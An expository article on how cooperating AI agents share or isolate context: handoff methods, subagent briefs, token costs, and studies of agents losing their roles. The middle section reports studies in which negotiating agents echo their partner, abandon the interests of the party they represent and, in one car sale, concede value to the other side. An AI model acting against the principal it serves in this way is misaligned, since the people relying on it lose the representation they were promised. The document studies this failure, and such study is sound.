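# Context isolation and summarized handoffs between cooperating AI agents

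## What an AI agent sees of its partners' work

Context isolation and summarized handoffs are two ways to limit how much of one AI agent's text another agent reads when several work on the same task. An AI agent is a large language model (a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives) running in a loop with tools. The model writes a request, such as a web search, then ordinary software carries it out and returns the result as more text. The loop repeats until the model writes a final answer. In a multi-agent system, several such loops share a job. Commonly, a lead agent splits the task, starts subagents, sends each a brief and combines their reports. An agent's transcript is the full record of what it did, including its messages, tool calls, tool results and sometimes its reasoning. Context isolation means that an agent works without seeing the other agents' transcripts.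 In a summarized handoff, one agent passes work to another as a shortened account instead of the transcript.

The practical reason for splitting a task is that a group of agents can process more text than one agent can, according to *Context Engineering 2.0* (Hua, Ye and colleagues, 2025). But *Multi Agent*, part of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect software, warns that multi-agent designs often do no better than one agent in a simple loop. It advises developers to build the single agent first and measure against it. Developers who do split the task then have to decide how much of the others' work each agent reads.

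In an imaginary case, a user asks for a report on a city's water supply, and a lead agent uses three subagents: a researcher, a drafter and a reviewer. The researcher opens about thirty documents and finds two figures for leakage, the share of treated water that escapes from the pipes. The water company puts it at 18 percent and the regulator at 27. After more searching, the researcher learns that the figures differ because the company leaves out leaks on customers' own pipes, and it settles on 27. It also finds one high nitrate reading at a well, but stops looking into it when it can't find a second source. The drafter then states confidently that the city loses 27 percent of its water. Next the lead agent starts the reviewer.

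### The context window and its labels

The reviewer begins with no memory of the earlier work, even if the same model has just played the researcher and the drafter. A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next except the parameters set in training. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface that programs use to call the company's Claude models as stateless, meaning that the program sends the whole conversation again with every request. Anthropic has a beta feature that stores the conversation on its own side so that later requests carry only the new messages, but the model still has only that conversation to work from, and a stored thread expires five minutes after its last request.

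Everything the reviewer knows about the drafter therefore comes from text that software put in its context window, which is all the text a model can read when it produces its next output. Engineers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory and counts the model's own response as part of it. Current windows are large. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets a developer choose how full a subagent's window may get before the software shortens its contents, and the permitted range is 100,000 to 1,000,000 tokens, according to Anthropic. However, a newer edition of *Context windows* adds that accuracy and recall decline as the token count grows, an effect engineers call context rot. He (2026), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, traces the finding to tests that ask a model to find a single fact hidden in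 a long text.

A typical context window opens with the system prompt, standing instructions about what the model is and how it should behave. For the reviewer, that might be a sentence or two about checking reports for errors and unsupported claims. Descriptions of the available tools accompany it. The turns of the conversation follow, labeled "user" for what comes in and "assistant" for what the model wrote. Tool calls and their results appear among the turns and accumulate quickly, since one search can return pages of text. In the edition of its guide that covers the Claude 4.6 generation, Anthropic describes an interface that drops the model's reasoning from earlier turns and keeps it only while a tool call is in progress. So even a full transcript may lack the thinking behind a choice, unless the agent also wrote it into a message.

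The labels were first used for conversations between one person and one model, and there is none for a second assistant. Anthropic trains its models on alternating user and assistant turns, and its interface merges consecutive turns that have the same label. The label also does not establish who wrote the text, since a program can send "assistant" turns that no model produced. Software that passes the drafter's paragraphs to the reviewer therefore has to use one of the existing labels. Under "assistant", the paragraphs look like the reviewer's own earlier words, and the interface merges them with any adjacent text that the reviewer did write. Under "user", they look like a request. As the result of a tool call, they look like material that the reviewer fetched.

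*Architecting efficient context-aware multi-agent framework for production* (Lin, 2025) describes what goes wrong in the first of these placements. Lin, who leads work on Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), an open-source toolkit for building agents, writes that a new agent given its predecessor's "assistant" messages will hallucinate that it performed those actions itself. ADK therefore rewrites the history at the moment of transfer. It presents the earlier agent's messages as background, with a tag attributing them to, for example, Agent B, and marks that agent's tool calls as another agent's. Lin bases this on engineering experience and does not report how often the confusion occurs or how much the rewriting reduces it.

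A developer's post on Google's forum, *Is there a configuration to prevent ADK from sending previous agent output*, describes chaining a summarizing agent to a translating agent and inserting only the summary into the translator's instructions. The translator's context window also contained a line saying that the summarizer had "said" something, followed by the summarizer's entire output. This is one user's account of one setup, but it suggests that the text an agent receives can differ from what its designer meant to pass.

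Claude Code also guards against a lead agent mistaking part of a subagent's report for a user's or an assistant's turn. The report may contain a line that imitates a turn's label, perhaps copied from a web page. Before the lead agent reads the report, Claude Code inserts a backslash so that the line reads as ordinary text, and adds a header identifying the report as a subagent's output.

### Ways of passing on the work

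A designer can give the reviewer anything from the full transcript of its partners' work to the name of a file. Several toolkits pass on the full transcript by default. OpenAI's *Handoffs*, a page in the documentation for its agent toolkit, explains that the new agent takes over the conversation and sees all of its history. In Inspect, UK AISI's toolkit, the next agent also reads the whole shared history by default, and its own messages join that history when it finishes. The exception is system messages, which the software removes because instructions written for one agent easily confuse another. A developer can also remove the tool calls, so that the next agent does not get the wrong idea about which tools it has.

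A forked subagent starts with a copy of the lead agent's whole conversation. In Qwen's *Fork Subagent Design*, the fork receives the lead's system prompt, tools and messages, followed by the new task. Because everything before the task is identical to what the lead has already sent, the provider can reuse its earlier computation. Anthropic says a fork therefore costs less than a fresh subagent when the task needs the same background. The lead gets back only the fork's final result. This kind of fork also inherits the lead's system prompt, so a reviewer created this way learns its role only from the task at the end. *Subagents*, the manual for Letta's agent toolkit, describes a variant in which the fork copies the conversation but has its own system prompt.

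When only final messages are passed on, the reviewer gets each partner's closing message word for word but none of the work that led to it. Inspect has a filter for this. It also lets one agent use another as a tool, sending it a single piece of text and getting back its last assistant message. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends the tool arrangement when the main agent should stay responsible for the final answer.

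A summary condenses the work before it reaches the reviewer. The partner itself, the lead agent or a separate step in the software may write it, so the wording may not be the partner's. A list of facts puts selected items into fixed fields. In Hua and colleagues' comparison, summaries are easy to produce but, as plain text, do not show how events connect. A fixed format makes individual facts easier to retrieve and relate, but software that fills in the fields reliably is hard to build.

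The handoff with the least initial text gives the reviewer only a pointer, the name or location of a file. Instead of pasting a five-megabyte table into the conversation, for example, ADK shows the agent a name and a short description, loads the contents if the agent asks for them, and by default removes them afterwards. An agent that opens every file may still end up with as much text in its context window as one that started with the transcript.

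In the water case, the reviewer always needs the draft, but how much of the work behind it the reviewer also receives can vary.

| Way of passing the work | What the reviewer reads besides the draft |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | All thirty documents, both leakage figures and the search that explained the gap, the abandoned nitrate question, the drafter's false starts |
| Forked conversation | The user's request, the lead agent's briefs to the researcher and the drafter, and the reports they sent back, but not their searches |
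| Final messages only | The researcher's closing report in its own words: "Leakage is 27 percent by the regulator's count. The company's 18 percent leaves out customers' pipes." |
| Summary | "Research is complete. Sources disagreed on leakage; the draft follows the regulator." |
| List of facts | Leakage: 27 percent. Source: regulator. Status: confirmed. |
| Pointer to a file | "Research notes are in the file water-notes." |

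The nitrate reading is certain to reach the reviewer only in the top row. In the lower rows, it depends on whether the researcher chose to include the reading in its report or whether the reviewer opens the notes. The ranking by length is only a rule of thumb, because a fork of a lead agent that has worked all day can be longer than the full transcript of a subagent that ran for two minutes.

Toolkits differ in how much context a new subagent starts with. In Letta, a new subagent is a fork unless the developer asks for one that starts with only the prompt. In Claude Code, a subagent starts without the lead's conversation unless it is a fork. ADK supports both arrangements. An agent used as a tool reads its instructions and the files it needs, while an agent that takes over the conversation gets the caller's full context by default, or no earlier history if the developer sets the option to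 "none". Infrastructure can also limit the choice. Microsoft (2026) describes a project whose agents ran as separate services with no shared infrastructure, so any context had to be sent in the message.

### Handoff and compaction

In the OpenAI and Inspect toolkits, a "handoff" is a transfer of control to another agent, usually with the whole history. A summarized handoff is narrower, because the next agent gets a shortened account instead of the transcript. A transfer of control can also use a summary. For example, the code reference for OpenAI's *Handoffs* lists a function that summarizes the earlier transcript for the agent taking over.

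In compaction, an agent also reads a summary, but of its own work. When the agent's context window fills up, software replaces the older part with a shorter version so the agent can continue its task. In ADK, Lin explains, this happens once the session passes a set threshold, such as a number of calls. A model summarizes older events in overlapping stretches, and the software adds each summary to the session's log as a new event. It can then prune the original events.

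After compaction, the researcher has the same system prompt and tools, and the summary covers work it did itself. A reviewer who receives a summarized handoff has different instructions and did not take part in that work. A phrase like "the usual problem with the company's figures" might be enough for the researcher, whose recent turns still mention the problem, but useless to the reviewer. If the researcher's context window fills up before it writes its report, it writes from a compacted record, and the reviewer gets a summary of a summary. Claude Code stores subagents' transcripts in separate files, which the lead agent's compaction does not change, so the detail may survive on disk after it has left every context window.

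Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends a fresh subagent for reviewing work because it does not inherit the assumptions and blind spots of the conversation that produced it. It also says that when each step needs the full output of the one before, a single session is usually cleaner than a series of subagents. It gives no measurements for either recommendation. Both recommendations apply to the water report. A reviewer that has never read the drafter's brochure prose may be less prone to role bleed, in which an agent takes on the role, aims or writing style of the agent it works with. But that reviewer may also pass a report that omits nitrate, because it has no reason to expect any mention of it. Does reading less of a partner's text keep an agent in its own role, and how much information and coherence does the group lose as a result?

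## How a partner's text pulls an agent out of its role

A language model predicts what comes next from all the text in its context window, so after twenty pages of cheerful brochure prose, the most likely continuation is more brochure prose. This tendency to continue the patterns, style and stance of the text in the window is called in-context imitation. People use it deliberately when they paste three product descriptions into a chat and ask for a fourth, expecting it to match. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, connect the same ability to agents losing their roles. Citing earlier research, they argue that a model infers from the preceding text what kind of exchange it is in and then reproduces the patterns of that exchange, including its style.

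In the water case, a sentence or two of the system prompt describes the reviewer's role. If the reviewer also reads the drafter's transcript, much of its context window is the drafter's work, including false starts and remarks that a paragraph now reads well. The reviewer is supposed to judge this material, but it is also a long sample of text in which leakage is taken to be 27 percent and the report is nearly finished. Mild role bleed could make the reviewer's comments sound like a brochure. More serious role bleed could lead the reviewer to polish the draft and stop looking for errors. The studies below mostly measure the serious form, in conversations between two agents rather than in handoffs of finished work.

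### Role flipping in 2023

Li, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) gave an early report of the problem in *CAMEL*. They wanted two agents to complete a task together without a person steering them. One agent played a user who gives instructions, such as a stock trader who wants a trading program, and the other played an assistant who carries them out, such as a Python programmer. Both ran on OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. For one dataset, the researchers paired each of 50 assistant roles with each of 50 user roles and used 10 tasks per pair, which gave 25,000 conversations.

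Li and colleagues found that in some conversations the assistant began giving instructions and the user followed them. They called this role flipping and noted that it is more likely when the assistant asks questions. They also saw assistants that only repeated the user's instruction, and pairs that thanked each other or said goodbye over and over. Some agents seemed to recognize that they were stuck in these loops but could not get out. The repeated instructions and endless thanks look like in-context imitation, since the agent's next message copies the one it just read.

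In *CAMEL*, both agents' system prompts included "Never flip roles!", and the assistant's added "Never instruct me!" The software also ended a conversation as soon as the assistant gave an instruction. The paper does not report how often either safeguard was needed, so it shows that role flipping happens but not how common it was.

### The echoing study

*Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) measures the problem. In its experiments, run at Salesforce, a customer's agent and a seller's agent negotiate over a hotel room, a car or a supply contract. Each agent has an identity, an objective, its own tools and a private scoring rule. In the hotel setting, the customer agent looks for a room with a king bed and Wi-Fi for at most $150. It gains a point for every dollar it saves and must not reveal its budget. The hotel agent is instructed to raise the hotel's revenue and can look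 up rooms and prices that the customer agent cannot see.

The researchers tested 22 versions of the customer agent, built on models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, some at several levels of reasoning effort. They paired each version with three seller agents, for 66 configurations, and ran more than 2,500 conversations.

They define echoing in terms of the message *mₜ = πᵢ(sₜ, mₜ₋₁)* that agent *i* writes at turn *t*. Here *πᵢ* is the agent's model, *mₜ₋₁* is the partner's latest message and *sₜ* is the agent's private state, which includes its copy of the conversation, its reasoning, its tool results and its instructions. Echoing occurs when the language or decisions in *mₜ* match the partner's identity instead of the agent's own. Agreeing to a compromise on price does not count. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged each complete conversation, reporting whether echoing had occurred, which agent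 was responsible and which message showed it first.

In one of the hotel conversations, a customer agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro and a hotel agent running on GPT-5 settled on $140 for one night. The customer agent gave the guest's name as John Smith, and the hotel agent confirmed the booking and told Mr. Smith he was all set. The customer agent then sent almost the same confirmation back to the hotel, also addressed to Mr. Smith, and added, "We look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel!" The customer agent's instructions do not mention the hotel's name, so it presumably picked the name up from its partner's messages.

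Other cases look less like copying. In a supply negotiation, the seller wrote that it had no details for a battery cell in its catalog. The customer agent, running on OpenAI's o3 at high reasoning effort, replied with a formal offer to supply 100,000 of the cells at $3.20 each. It had taken over the seller's role, but the seller had made no such offer for it to repeat.

Echoing rates ranged from 5 to 70 percent depending on the model and the domain, though the detailed breakdown shows slightly wider extremes. Customer agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64 to 73 percent of conversations in each of the three sales settings, and those running on GPT-5 in 2 to 10 percent. Some models' rates depended heavily on the setting. GPT-4o, for example, echoed in 58 percent of conversations in car sales, 25 percent in hotel booking and 17 percent in supply contracts. Meta's Llama 3.1 models,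 which are older and less capable than most of the others, echoed in only about 9 and 12 percent. The researchers conclude that training matters more than size.

Reasoning before answering lowered the average rate only from 37.7 to 32.8 percent, and low, medium and high effort gave nearly identical results. In the reasoning that Shekkizhar and colleagues inspected, models rarely checked whether a message suited their assigned role, and often inferred the role from the conversation. The researchers caution that such reasoning may justify a reply after the fact instead of producing it. Clearer instructions did not solve the problem either. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed above 60 percent even when its prompt stated that it represented only the customer's interests and was not responsible for the hotel's success.

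These rates depend on the judge. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o on 91.1 percent of 150 conversations, but rejected about 13 percent of the cases it had flagged. On another sample, GPT-4o flagged 28.0 percent of conversations and three other judge models flagged 38.3 to 46.2 percent. The differences between the tested models are therefore more reliable than any single rate.

The first echo came at turn 7.6 on average. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the agent follows its instructions less closely as the conversation gets longer. However, conversations with echoing lasted only 9.6 turns on average, so echoing tended to start near the end, when the customer and the hotel confirm the deal and say goodbye. Their lines sound most alike at that stage. The study did not separate the effect of length from the effect of the closing stage.

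About 93 percent of the conversations ended in a completed deal. The researchers looked for echoing only in those, so a measure of task completion would have scored every echoing conversation they found as a success. For the same reason, their data can't show whether echoing makes a deal more likely to fall through. Echoing does not always hurt the agent that slips out of its role. In one car sale, the seller offered a car for $35,500 and a backup camera for another $500. The buyer's agent said, as if it worked for the dealer, that it could include the camera and keep the total at $35,000, and the sales agent accepted.

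Cooperating agents are perhaps closer to the study's fourth setting, a medical consultation, in which doctor and patient have no competing goals. Echoing was much rarer there and appeared in only a few models, but it reached 30 percent with the smaller Llama model, which had averaged about 12 percent in the sales settings. In one case, a patient agent interpreted its own blood sugar readings and told the doctor that "your diabetes" might not be well controlled. The researchers think the doctor's clear authority may protect both roles. They also say echoing is harder to judge in this setting, because two people who share knowledge can legitimately sound alike.

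The experiment also bears on context isolation, because each agent had private instructions, tools and reasoning, and only finished messages passed between them. In the water case, that is close to giving the reviewer its partners' final messages without their transcripts. The agents echoed anyway, so private state alone does not prevent role bleed. Private state may still reduce role bleed, but the study did not test this because it had no comparison in which the agents read each other's full transcripts. The agents also traded messages for many turns, whereas a subagent typically receives one brief and sends back one report.

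Shekkizhar and colleagues tried two further remedies. Periodic reminders of the agent's identity disrupted the conversations. A required field in which the agent states its role with every reply cut echoing to about 9 percent in the GPT and Claude models.

### Evidence from 2026 models

The echoing study used models from 2024 and 2025, and apparently no one has published a repeat of the experiment on models from 2026. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest measurement. It had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each conversation ran for 28 turns, half of them the student's. After every four turns, four models rated the symptoms visible in the latest stretch on a clinical scale from 0 to 54.

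In the 200 conversations without correction, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. Repeating the whole persona description during the conversation slowed the later decline by 35 to 38 percent but did not stop it. So newer models also lose an assigned character over a long conversation. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports persona drift in 23 frontier models during long coding sessions.

Neither result shows how often an agent echoes its partner. Leins and colleagues measured how much of the persona was left, not what replaced it. The friend in the ADHD experiment was a neutral conversation partner, so the score would fall whether the student began to sound like the friend or went back to sounding like an ordinary chatbot.

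### Three explanations

In an appendix to *SPASM*, Luo and Laban propose three hypotheses for why agents lose their roles in conversation: ambiguous role labels, a trained habit of acting as the assistant, and feedback between the two agents. They say all three can be partly true.

One explanation is that chat formats have no label for a second assistant. If software gives both agents the same transcript with the same labels, one of them sees its partner's words under the assistant label, where its own should be. Chat models learn in training what a user's message looks like and what an assistant should write next, so the mislabeled agent may continue from its partner's words as if it had written them. For example, an agent playing a client who wants advice might start giving advice.

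Luo and Laban's remedy, egocentric projection, stores the dialogue under neutral speaker names. Before an agent reads it, every message is relabeled as coming from "self" or "partner", with the wording and order unchanged. In their experiment, human reviewers found no echoing after the relabeling. Since the agents still read all of their partner's text, this suggests that reading it is not enough to cause echoing.

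But wrong labels probably do not account for the Salesforce results. The code for the identity reminders searches an agent's history for its latest message under "assistant" and adds the reminder there. This suggests that each agent already had its own copy of the conversation with its own messages correctly labeled, yet the agents still echoed. Both findings can hold if a chat label indicates who serves whom as well as who wrote the message. A customer agent's own messages appear under "assistant" and the hotel's under "user", the arrangement in which a model normally provides the service. "Self" and "partner" do not imply that either side serves the other. This is an inference from the two setups, and neither study tested it.

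The training explanation places the cause in the model itself. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it to cooperate, explain things and make suggestions, but rarely to play a customer who hesitates, complains or withholds information. A model that plays a customer may therefore drift back to the assistant's manner, especially when its partner's messages constantly provide examples of it. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest a similar cause and found that customer agents echoed more than seller agents. The offer to supply battery cells also fits this explanation, because the agent moved into the supplier's role even though its partner had made no offer for it to copy.

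Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for this habit in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They worked mainly with Qwen 3.5 9B. They had the model reflect on each of 720 conversations from the user's side and from the assistant's, then took the difference between the average activations for the two perspectives. This difference is a direction in the activations that corresponds to the user's role. Most of the 20 assistant-like traits they examined, such as being cooperative or accommodating, pointed the opposite way, although each relationship was modest. When the researchers pushed the activations toward the user direction, the model wrote shorter and more casual requests.

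This explanation also suggests that an agent can slip out of its role without reading any partner's text. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes simulated customers that open a conversation by introducing themselves as customer service agents. One of these models, UserLM-8b, had been trained specifically to write like a user, so such training does not guarantee a stable role. *Sell More, Play Less* (2026) also attributes role switching in simulated customers to assistant training. Its remedy is further training on more than 8,000 sales dialogues and then on a smaller set of corrected examples.

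According to the feedback explanation, the first slip grows because each agent reads the other's messages. A small departure from one role can look like the new norm for the conversation. The partner adapts, its reply reinforces the change, and the two grow more alike. Luo and Laban print a conversation that shows how this might happen. A client who feels overwhelmed by financial planning soon asks whether the adviser has thought about making a budget. The adviser agrees that a budget helps. Ten turns later, the client offers to be there for the adviser, and the adviser thanks it for the support.

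Jeong and colleagues' experiment suggests that a role can weaken even without this loop. In 100 conversations of 20 to 40 messages, a model played the user while the assistant's messages came from a recorded conversation, so they could not adapt to what the model wrote. The model's activation along the user direction still declined over the course of the conversations. But the model also read its own earlier replies, so it may have been reinforcing its own slips.

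The explanations lead to different predictions about limiting what an agent reads. Luo and Laban discuss only relabeling, so the predictions in the table below for hiding and shortening the partner's text are inferences from the causes they describe.

| Explanation | If the partner's text is hidden | If it is shortened | If it is relabeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous role labels | Echoing stops, because no partner text remains to be mislabeled | Little change if the summary still appears under the wrong label | Echoing stops or nearly stops |
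| Trained habit of acting as the assistant | Agents playing customers or clients still slip, but less often | A small improvement, and less if the summary reads like an assistant's answer | A partial improvement |
| Feedback between agents | One agent's slip cannot spread to the other | An improvement if the summary leaves out the slip and its wording | Slips spread more slowly |

If in-context imitation were the only thing pulling an agent out of its role, hiding the partner's text would work best, and summarizing it would help to the extent that the summary changed the wording. Relabeling the text would help less, because the agent would still see the phrases it imitates.

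When a researcher, a drafter and a reviewer work for the same lead agent and each sends only one report, the feedback explanation predicts few problems, because a slip has little chance to grow in one exchange. Under the training explanation, the reviewer could still have trouble. Its job is to find fault, and a trained tendency to be agreeable could soften its criticism even if it never read the drafter's transcript. The three roles otherwise resemble an assistant's, so none of the agents has to resist its training the way a simulated customer does.

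## Subagents with separate context windows

Starting an agent with an empty conversation isolates it from its partners' words more thoroughly than relabeling those words does. Many developers already do this, mostly to save room in the lead agent's context window. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* recommends a subagent for any side task that would otherwise fill the main conversation with search results, logs or files that nobody will need again.

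### From brief to report

The cycle begins when the lead agent makes a tool call. In the water case, the call names the researcher and contains a brief. Ordinary software then builds a new context window from the researcher's system prompt, the descriptions of its tools and the brief, leaving out the lead's conversation with the user.

According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an ordinary Claude Code subagent also receives the project's CLAUDE.md files, which hold the developer's standing instructions, and a snapshot of the code repository, but not the lead's output style or automatically saved memory. The handbook warns, "Fresh is not the same as independent." A drafter and a reviewer that both start from the same project file will share any mistake in it.

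The researcher then works in its own loop, and the pages it opens accumulate in its own context window. This isolation doesn't always extend to files. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) explain in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* that a subagent in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, keeps its own conversation but works in the same folder as the main agent.

When the researcher finishes, its last message becomes the result of the lead's tool call. In *Subagents vs Agent Skills*, Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) write the growth of the lead's context as *cₜ₊₁ = cₜ ⊕ (rₜ, kₜ, xₜ, oₜ)*. Here *cₜ* is the lead's context at turn *t*, *rₜ* is the text it writes, *kₜ* is the tool it picks, *xₜ* is what it sends to the tool, *oₜ* is what the tool returns, and ⊕ means adding to the end. When the tool is a subagent, *xₜ* is the brief and *oₜ* is only the text of the subagent's last turn.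 If the researcher reads 120,000 tokens of documents and reports in 800, the lead's window grows by 800 tokens plus the length of the brief.

Only a subagent's final message enters the lead's context window, so the lead may never learn of a finding that the message leaves out. Piriyakulkij and colleagues guard against this by prompting their subagents to put their results in the final message, to state the exact path of any file they made, and not to end without reporting.

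The lead may accept the report or start another subagent. In Codex, it can also send more work to the same one. *Persistent Retrieval for Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a search subagent that keeps its own context for the whole conversation with the user, so follow-up questions can draw on earlier searches. This subagent can also skip the report by marking a search as its last. The software then passes the retrieved text straight to the lead, which saves one model call.

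Descriptions of available subagents also take up space in the lead's context window. Claude Code's lead reads a short description of each subagent to choose among them, and the program warns developers when the descriptions they wrote exceed 15,000 tokens in total. A subagent's system prompt loads only when that subagent runs, so longer instructions belong there.

### What a brief contains

A new subagent has to learn almost everything about its job from the brief. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) lists four things a subagent needs: an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. At first, the company's engineers let the lead agent write short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then looked into the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains.

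A lead agent that told three subagents to "research the city's water" could expect a similar result. A fuller brief for the leakage question might read:

> Find out what share of its treated water the city loses to leaks, in the latest year for which both the water company and the regulator give a figure. Send back each figure with its year, its source and what it counts, and say which one you would use and why. Read the company's and the regulator's own reports before news stories. Another agent is covering water quality. Stop after about fifteen searches, and list anything important you noticed but did not follow up.

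The last request lets the subagent include the nitrate reading in the report, even though the reading lies outside its assignment. The limit on searches also has a practical origin. Early versions of Anthropic's system sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question, so the engineers added rules to the lead agent's prompt about how many agents and tool calls to use. Finding a simple fact needs one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls. A direct comparison might need two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research might use more than ten subagents.

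*Mosaic* (2026) includes a similar instruction for a lead agent. Each task must be focused and self-contained, and state what to investigate and what result or evidence to return. The lead starts one to three subagents at a time and may start more when the results reveal a gap. It must not assume that the results are correct.

However, a brief can carry the lead's assumptions into a fresh window. A reviewer told to "confirm that leakage is 27 percent" already has the answer it is supposed to check, even though it has read none of the drafter's work.

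### Anthropic's research system

The best-known results for this design come from the research feature of Anthropic's Claude. A lead agent plans the search and saves the plan outside its context window, because the software truncates the window beyond 200,000 tokens. It starts three to five subagents at once, and each searches and judges what it finds. The lead reads their reports and decides whether to start more. Finally, a separate agent matches the claims in the finished text to their sources. Working in parallel, both across subagents and within each one, cut research time by up to 90 percent on complex questions.

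The multi-agent system, with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 percent on an internal research test. In one example from Anthropic, the task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The single agent searched slowly, one company after another, and failed, while the multi-agent system divided up the companies and found the answer.

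The multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while an ordinary agent uses about 4 times as many. Anthropic's engineers found that token use alone explained 80 percent of the variance in performance on BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information on the web. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought that to 95 percent.

These are the company's own figures for models from 2025, and they make the 90.2 percent hard to interpret. Anthropic writes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help spend enough tokens. If so, a single agent with the same budget might have achieved some of the gain. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) tests this idea with three model families, five multi-agent designs and two sets of multi-step reasoning questions. When every system had the same budget of reasoning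 tokens, the single agent matched or beat the groups, except when the researchers sufficiently degraded its ability to use its context. This exception is relevant to web research because a long search can also degrade a single agent's use of its context.

### Why splitting a task saves tokens on paper

Several agents use more tokens than one, even though splitting a task should save a lot of re-reading. The model reads the whole conversation again with every request. If one agent makes 40 tool calls and each adds 4,000 tokens, it reads 4,000 tokens of results after the first call, 8,000 after the second, and 160,000 after the fortieth. The total is 4,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 40), or 3.28 million tokens.

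If each of four subagents makes 10 calls, it reads 4,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 10), or 220,000 tokens, and together they read 0.88 million. For *n* calls that each add *a* tokens, one agent reads *a·n(n + 1)/2* tokens, while *k* subagents that split the calls equally read *a·n(n/k + 1)/2* in total. The subagent totals exclude the briefs, the reports and anything that more than one subagent has to read.

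Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, prove a more general version. They treat a task as a chain of steps and link an earlier step to a later one if the later decision would be worse without it. A bridge edge is a link whose removal splits the task into two unconnected parts. In the water case, the leakage research and the nitrate research might be connected only through the final report. If software cuts a task at a bridge edge, the second part has to re-read only the one item it depends on instead of everything that came before, so the total amount read can never rise.

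The proof assumes that someone knows the whole course of the work in advance and divides it in the right place, and that the amount of work stays fixed. When Yuan and colleagues ran three existing multi-agent methods on four sets of tasks with two models, the methods used more input tokens than the single agent in 22 of 24 comparisons. Their own method, which starts a subagent only where it predicts a bridge edge, used fewer in five of eight. Every method produced at least as many output tokens as the single agent, and usually more.

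Part of the explanation is price. Providers charge less when a request begins with text they have already processed. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Lyu and colleagues list $4 per million new input tokens and $0.40 per million cached ones. Applied to the example, these prices shrink the advantage:

| | One agent, 40 calls | Four subagents, 10 calls each |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of results read in all | 3.28 million | 0.88 million |
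| Read for the first time, at full price | 0.16 million | 0.16 million |
| Read again, at the cached price | 3.12 million | 0.72 million |
| Cost of reading | $1.89 | $0.93 |

The single agent reads nearly four times as many tokens as the subagents but costs only about twice as much. The cost of the subagents' briefs and reports reduces that saving.

The discount also depends on the start of the context staying the same. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *SmoothAgent* that when software changes the start, the provider has to repeat the computation, which also delays the reply. A fresh subagent starts with its own text, and according to *ContextPipe* (2026), the subagent's first request is a full cache miss unless the software makes it share a beginning with its parent.

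Long subagent instructions add input tokens each time the lead agent delegates. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) counts the input tokens in a system that delegates work as the user asks follow-up questions. With short subagent prompts, a one-turn conversation used 7,166 tokens and a three-turn conversation used 18,235. With a policy document of about 3,000 tokens in the subagent's prompt, the totals were 9,469 and 23,481, because each delegation loaded the document again. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) also identifies re-reading shared documents as the main recurring overhead of its subagents, but it gives no exact token counts.

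The largest reason is probably that subagents do more work. On a test of long research reports, the single agent that Yuan and colleagues ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote 7 million tokens, while the multi-agent methods wrote 20 to 23 million. Output is expensive, at $20 per million tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four agents that each plan, search until they have enough and write up their results will make more than the 40 calls that one agent would have made.

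### What the extra tokens buy

Newer figures from outside the AI companies are much less favorable than Anthropic's, at least for programming. Lyu and colleagues had agents build whole programs from a description and scored the programs on hidden tests. They compared a single agent working alone with a main agent that could start up to 20 subagents on the same model and decide how to use them. The table shows average results for 30 randomly drawn tasks from ProgramBench, a benchmark that gives the agent a working copy of the program to imitate but not its source code. All three models are priced as GPT-5.6 Sol, so differences in cost reflect differences in token use.

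| Model | Tests passed, one agent | Tests passed, with subagents | Cost, one agent | Cost, with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | $5.69 | $18.32 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | $1.77 | $5.52 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | $5.50 | $14.30 |

The gain is small and uncertain. With GPT-5.6 Sol, two runs of the same setup on the same task differed by about 7 points on average. A single task accounts for 2.5 points of the GPT-6.1 Sol difference. At equal cost, subagents did not lead on either benchmark.

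Subagents did speed up work on the other benchmark, NL2Repo, which tests each part of a program separately. After five minutes, the group had passed 47.2 percent of the tests and the single agent 16.9 percent. When the subagents ran on a cheaper, weaker model, as Anthropic suggests for controlling costs, the group finished about 2 points below the single agent on both benchmarks and cost more.

To find out why the gain was larger on hard tasks, Lyu and colleagues ran 16 of them. Single agents tended to stop as soon as their own checks passed, while many hidden tests still failed. With GPT-5.6 Sol, subagents raised the average score by 8.8 points and the cost by 275 percent. Telling a single agent, in one added sentence, to probe the original program first and check every recorded behavior before finishing raised the score by 6.7 points and the cost by 50 percent. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the newest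 model, subagents added only 2.8 points, and the extra sentence added nothing.

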